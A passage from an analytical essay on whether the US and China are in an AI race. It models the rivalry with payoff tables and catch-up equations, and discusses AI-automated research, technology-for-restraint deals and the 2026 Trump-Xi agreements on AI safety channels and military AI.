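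He argues that the first assumption is false because leads vanish within months. On a leaderboard of users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion for Chinese ones. He concludes that giving up permanent safety for temporary speed "makes no sense".

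Those figures exaggerate how far China had caught up, because a percentage of a preference rating means little and the best models were close to the maximum score on MMLU. The gap also widened again in November 2026. But Abiri is right that the lead has been a matter of months.

His conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. Suppose a safety test delays each model by a month. A developer with a two-year lead loses a twenty-fourth of it, while one with a six-month lead loses a sixth, so a short lead could just as well be a reason to skip the test. In the game, a month's delay lowers a lone racer's payoff by 1 whether its lead is six months or 24, so with either lead the test is worth doing if it prevents more than 1 of expected damage.

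Abiri's argument against the second assumption is more useful. If safety rules hardly slow developers down, there is no tradeoff between safety and speed. It is plausible that a rule requiring developers to publish their safety plans would hardly slow them down, but not a rule making them wait six months before each release. Abiri also says that good rules can speed up innovation, as he believes environmental standards did for Tesla and BYD. The comparison is weak because those standards created customers for electric cars, whereas a testing requirement creates few new customers for AI.

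Both governments face pressure to loosen their AI rules. In July 2023, China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, though it kept security assessments and political censorship. Abiri cites scholars who link such leniency to competition with the United States. Each country can point to the other's looser rules as a reason to loosen its own.

### Is it a stag hunt?

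Babic and Wong reach a similar conclusion from the economics of public goods. They argue that a race needs a resource that is rival and non-excludable. AI models, in their view, are excludable, since OpenAI could shut out Chinese users, and non-rival, since anyone can run DeepSeek's models without using them up. They say such goods lead to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter does best by cooperating if the others can be trusted to do the same, and by chasing a rabbit otherwise.

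However, the game depends on how much each country gains or loses from each combination of choices, not on the type of good. Suppose each country can either cooperate, by sharing the cost of one project, or race. If one races, the other copies it. The same numbers as before then produce several different games.

| Case | Both cooperate | Both race | Race while the other cooperates | Cooperate while the other races | Type of game |
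|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Cooperating is always better |
| L = 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 5 | Chicken |
| L = 8 | 7 | 4 | 12 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| L = 8, and any racing costs both countries 6 in accidents | 7 | −2 | 6 | −4 | Stag hunt |

In a game of chicken, each country wants to race only if the other doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each wants to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating.

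With the original payoffs, no value of L gives a stag hunt. L would have to be less than 3 for neither side to want to break away from a cooperating partner, and more than 6 for neither to want to be left behind by a racing one. The stag hunt appears only when racing is dangerous for both. Babic and Wong mention such dangers, including reckless military use of AI and an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other. They may be right that the game is a stag hunt, but the reason would be that racing is dangerous, not that AI is non-rival.

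Military uses make cooperation harder because military advantage is relative. Even if two countries run the same model, only one can have the stronger army. Suppose a government cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. If the rival races, that difference is (10 − L) − (4 + L) = 6 − 2L if the government holds back and 0 if it races. The government therefore starts racing at a lead of three months instead of six. With the same technology and speed of copying, a lead of five months would make this government race, while a government that cares only about its own payoff would hold back.

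### The case for keeping a lead

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out the best-known argument for seeking a lead in AI in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that American chip controls could decide whether China got the millions of chips it would need for AI better than nearly all humans at most tasks. If China could not get those chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time. He thought this temporary lead might become lasting because AI can help build better AI.

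Babic and Wong accuse Amodei of emphasising safety at home while encouraging an arms race abroad. He has also called for coordination to slow frontier development, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions. The two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a developer with a year's lead can stop to investigate a worrying model, which is hardly possible with a rival one month behind. But a company could also use its lead to build the next model faster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

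US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a blunter case in September 2026, warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead does help defenders find flaws first, but finding flaws is only part of defending against attacks.

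In his first claim, Bessent assumes that the race has an end and that whoever gets there first keeps the prize. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, disagrees. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) describes several simultaneous contests: over the best models, computing power, whose technology other countries use, and AI in factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American companies ahead in advanced AI services and Chinese companies spreading cheaper models and putting AI into machines.

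Kahl thought American sales of H200 chips to China would make this outcome even more likely. Chinese companies have received few of them, but his forecast still looks reasonable. The best models in November 2026 were American, and China had far more factory robots.

Mixed leadership could save both countries money. Suppose they play the two-country game twice, once for models and once for robots, with a lead of two months in each. If the United States races only in models and China only in robots, each gets 6 as a racer and 8 as a copier, or 14 in total. That is as much as each would get from sharing the cost of both projects, and it doesn't require a treaty. If both countries race in both games, each gets 8 in total.

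This division of labour lasts only if a lead in one field doesn't produce a lead in the other. A model that could design better robots, chips and weapons would extend its owner's lead to all three.

### AI that does AI research

A short lead could become a lasting one if AI sped up AI research, because the leader's better models would help it build even better ones.

Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, and none of the work was fully autonomous. To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into types. Claude investigated how staff did each type, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over.

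These ratings may be too generous, since they come from Anthropic's own models. Even if they are accurate, a quarter of the work is not enough to transform the speed of research. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

With s = 0.26 and k = 10, research goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. With s = 0.9 and k = 10, it would go 5.3 times as fast. The formula leaves out the help that Claude gives with tasks that people still lead, so the real effect may already be larger. But an experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still takes a week when AI designs it.

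The independent evaluator METR reported a clearer sign of acceleration in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Standard formulas for how models improve with more computing power would suggest a slowdown. The figures cover one company's models and its own computer code. They also don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research and how much from more chips or better human ideas.

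#### Months that are worth more

Suppose AI capability doubles every year in two countries, one of which is six months ahead. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose the leader reaches a point where its models can do nearly all AI research, and its capability begins to double every 1.2 months. The follower reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled five times, making it 32 times the follower's. If the follower now speeds up just as much, the ratio stays at 32.

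The lag is six months both before and after the jump. Self-reinforcing research can make a lead decisive without lengthening it, because each month of lead becomes worth more. In the two-country game, if each month of lead is worth v instead of 1, racing becomes the best reply to a racing rival once v × L is more than 6, where L is the lead in months. That takes a lead of more than six months if each month is worth 1, but a one-month lead is enough if each is worth 7.

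The main disagreement behind the argument about racing is how much a lead of a few months matters. Abiri emphasizes how short the lead is, while Amodei expects each month to matter much more than it used to. Better measurements of the lag between Chinese and American models can't settle this. The pace of AI progress may also slow again if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

#### Would copying spread the gains?

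Copying would spread some of the advances that AI systems make. If a system found a better training method, a rival that learned the method could use it too. Rivals can catch up quickly, as DeepSeek did when it matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months. A follower could also use its own models to work out the leader's methods from small hints.

But the leader could keep its best research models to itself, so rivals couldn't train on their answers. Automated research also needs chips, so a rival with few chips could run far fewer automated researchers, even if it stole the weights. A developer that automated most of its research would therefore probably be harder to copy than today's developers, which sell access to their best models and whose best ideas spread when employees change jobs.

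### What copying means for safety

Dangerous abilities spread along with useful ones. Once someone publishes a model's weights, users can train away its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Abiri fears that frontier models will eventually guide modestly funded groups through making a pathogen more harmful, producing its DNA and releasing it into the air. If open-weight models are about five months behind the frontier, others can download a model with such an ability roughly five months after a company first builds one. The delay could be longer for some skills, as it was for hacking in July 2026.

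Those months give software companies time to repair flaws and laboratories that sell DNA time to improve their checks on orders. This defensive work is an argument for keeping a lead and not selling the model straight away.

Harm that spreads also changes the reason to race. Suppose the technology leaves each country worse off by 1 overall, instead of better off by 10. With a lead of two months, a lone racer gets −1 − 6 + 2 = −5, so neither country races. With a lead of eight months, the racer gets 1 and its rival −9. A country could then gain by developing something that makes the world worse off. Fast copying removes that temptation by shortening the lead, provided the government knows about the harm in advance.

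Safety methods can spread too, and the leader often has good reason to share them. If an accident with a Chinese model could hurt Americans, American developers benefit when Chinese models are safer. Anthropic, for example, checks its AI agents' actions before they happen and blocks about one in 47,000. Describing how such checks work does little to help a competitor build a stronger model.

But some safety methods also make models more capable. Researchers began training models on human preferences partly to make AI do what people want, and the same technique helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. A detailed test of hacking ability can also help train a model to hack. Developers therefore have to decide for each method what they can safely share.

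#### How long could a leader pause?

A trailing rival limits how long the leader can stop to make its models safe, but the limit depends on how the rival makes progress. The Nelson-Phelps model can show this with one addition. Let h be the rate at which the follower improves through its own research, so that

dA/dt = hA + Φ(T − A).

Each follower in the table starts at half the leader's level, which puts it 8.3 months behind because the leader has been growing at a rate of 1 a year. The leader then stops growing, so T stays constant.

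| Follower | h (a year) | Φ (a year) | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Does both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months |
| Mostly invents | 0.8 | 0.2 | 9.4 months |
| Only invents | 1 | 0 | 8.3 months |

A country that only copies never fully catches up with the leader. So if American officials are right that China stays close mainly by distilling American models, the United States can pause for longer without losing its lead than it could if Chinese developers made most of their advances themselves. Yet people often cite Chinese copying as a reason not to slow down.

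OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best model about a week after its release in November, so if Anthropic had paused alone, it would have lost its lead to another American company long before a Chinese one. To use the whole US lead over China for safety, American developers would have to pause together, which would probably require government involvement.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

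A leader could also offer its rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, examines a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares its discoveries in others. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power.

In one mathematical model, two countries build up knowledge, partly by luck. The first to develop "transformative" AI gains a great deal and the other loses. New technologies along the way may cause accidents that harm both. In each period, the countries choose whether to do research, and the leader can share some of what it has found.

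Money is a poor substitute for knowledge in such a deal. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise.

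The deal also depends on the size of the gap between the leader and the rival. When early AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a rival to stay out if the rival is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and the prize for winning is large, the rival must be close enough for the leader to want a deal. Under some conditions, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

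The two-country game gives a rough idea of why both sides might accept a deal in which the leader shares and the other country holds back. With an eight-month lead, both race and each gets a payoff of 4. If they make the deal and the leader shares enough to cut its lead to three months, each gets 7. Under the deal, any lead between zero and six months leaves both better off than racing, so the leader gains by deliberately making copying faster.

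Stafford and Trager find that such deals can survive even if neither country can fully check what the other is doing. They point out that a leader that hides a discovery from its partner usually can't sell products based on it either. This protection would be weaker for a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, but the Chinese government is unlikely to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company.

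#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have. They acknowledge that American protection of allies also helped limit the spread, and that critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

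Ukraine is one of their successes, because it gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s. Russia, which kept its own, has since invaded it twice. A government deciding whether to give up a powerful technology today would probably see Ukraine as a warning.

The precedent fits AI badly in another respect. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and fuel for a power station needs much less enrichment than a bomb does. But the same AI model can write accounting software and attack a power grid, so it is hard to say which technology the laggard should give up.

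Fast copying also weakens the leader's bargaining position, because a country won't give up much for knowledge it can get anyway. The United States would have to offer something it can still withhold, such as chips or the weights of closed models. China's lack of interest in the H200 suggests that chips might not be enough, although Washington asked for a 25% payment on those sales rather than for restraint.

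### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is much less than a technology deal.

Some people compared the US-China AI safety channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthrough.

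On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

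Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account described no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

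The next day, Bessent announced a more concrete result, saying the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be able to start a major military operation by itself. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the new agreement will work. An officer who approves each target after a two-second look might satisfy the wording, and the other country would have no way to tell.

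Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was possible. One country can warn the other about a dangerous accident without giving away the technology. Neither government has promised to slow down, and Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

Such measures could prevent a disaster, but they don't reduce the reward for being first, and they might increase the temptation to race. In the stag hunt above, if either country races, accidents lower both countries' payoffs by 6. A country that leaves the shared project gets 6, compared with 7 for staying. If better communication reduces the loss from accidents to 2, leaving gives it 10. Two countries that are already racing, as the United States and China are, would still benefit from better communication, because each would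 get 2 instead of −2.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle a set of tariff cuts.
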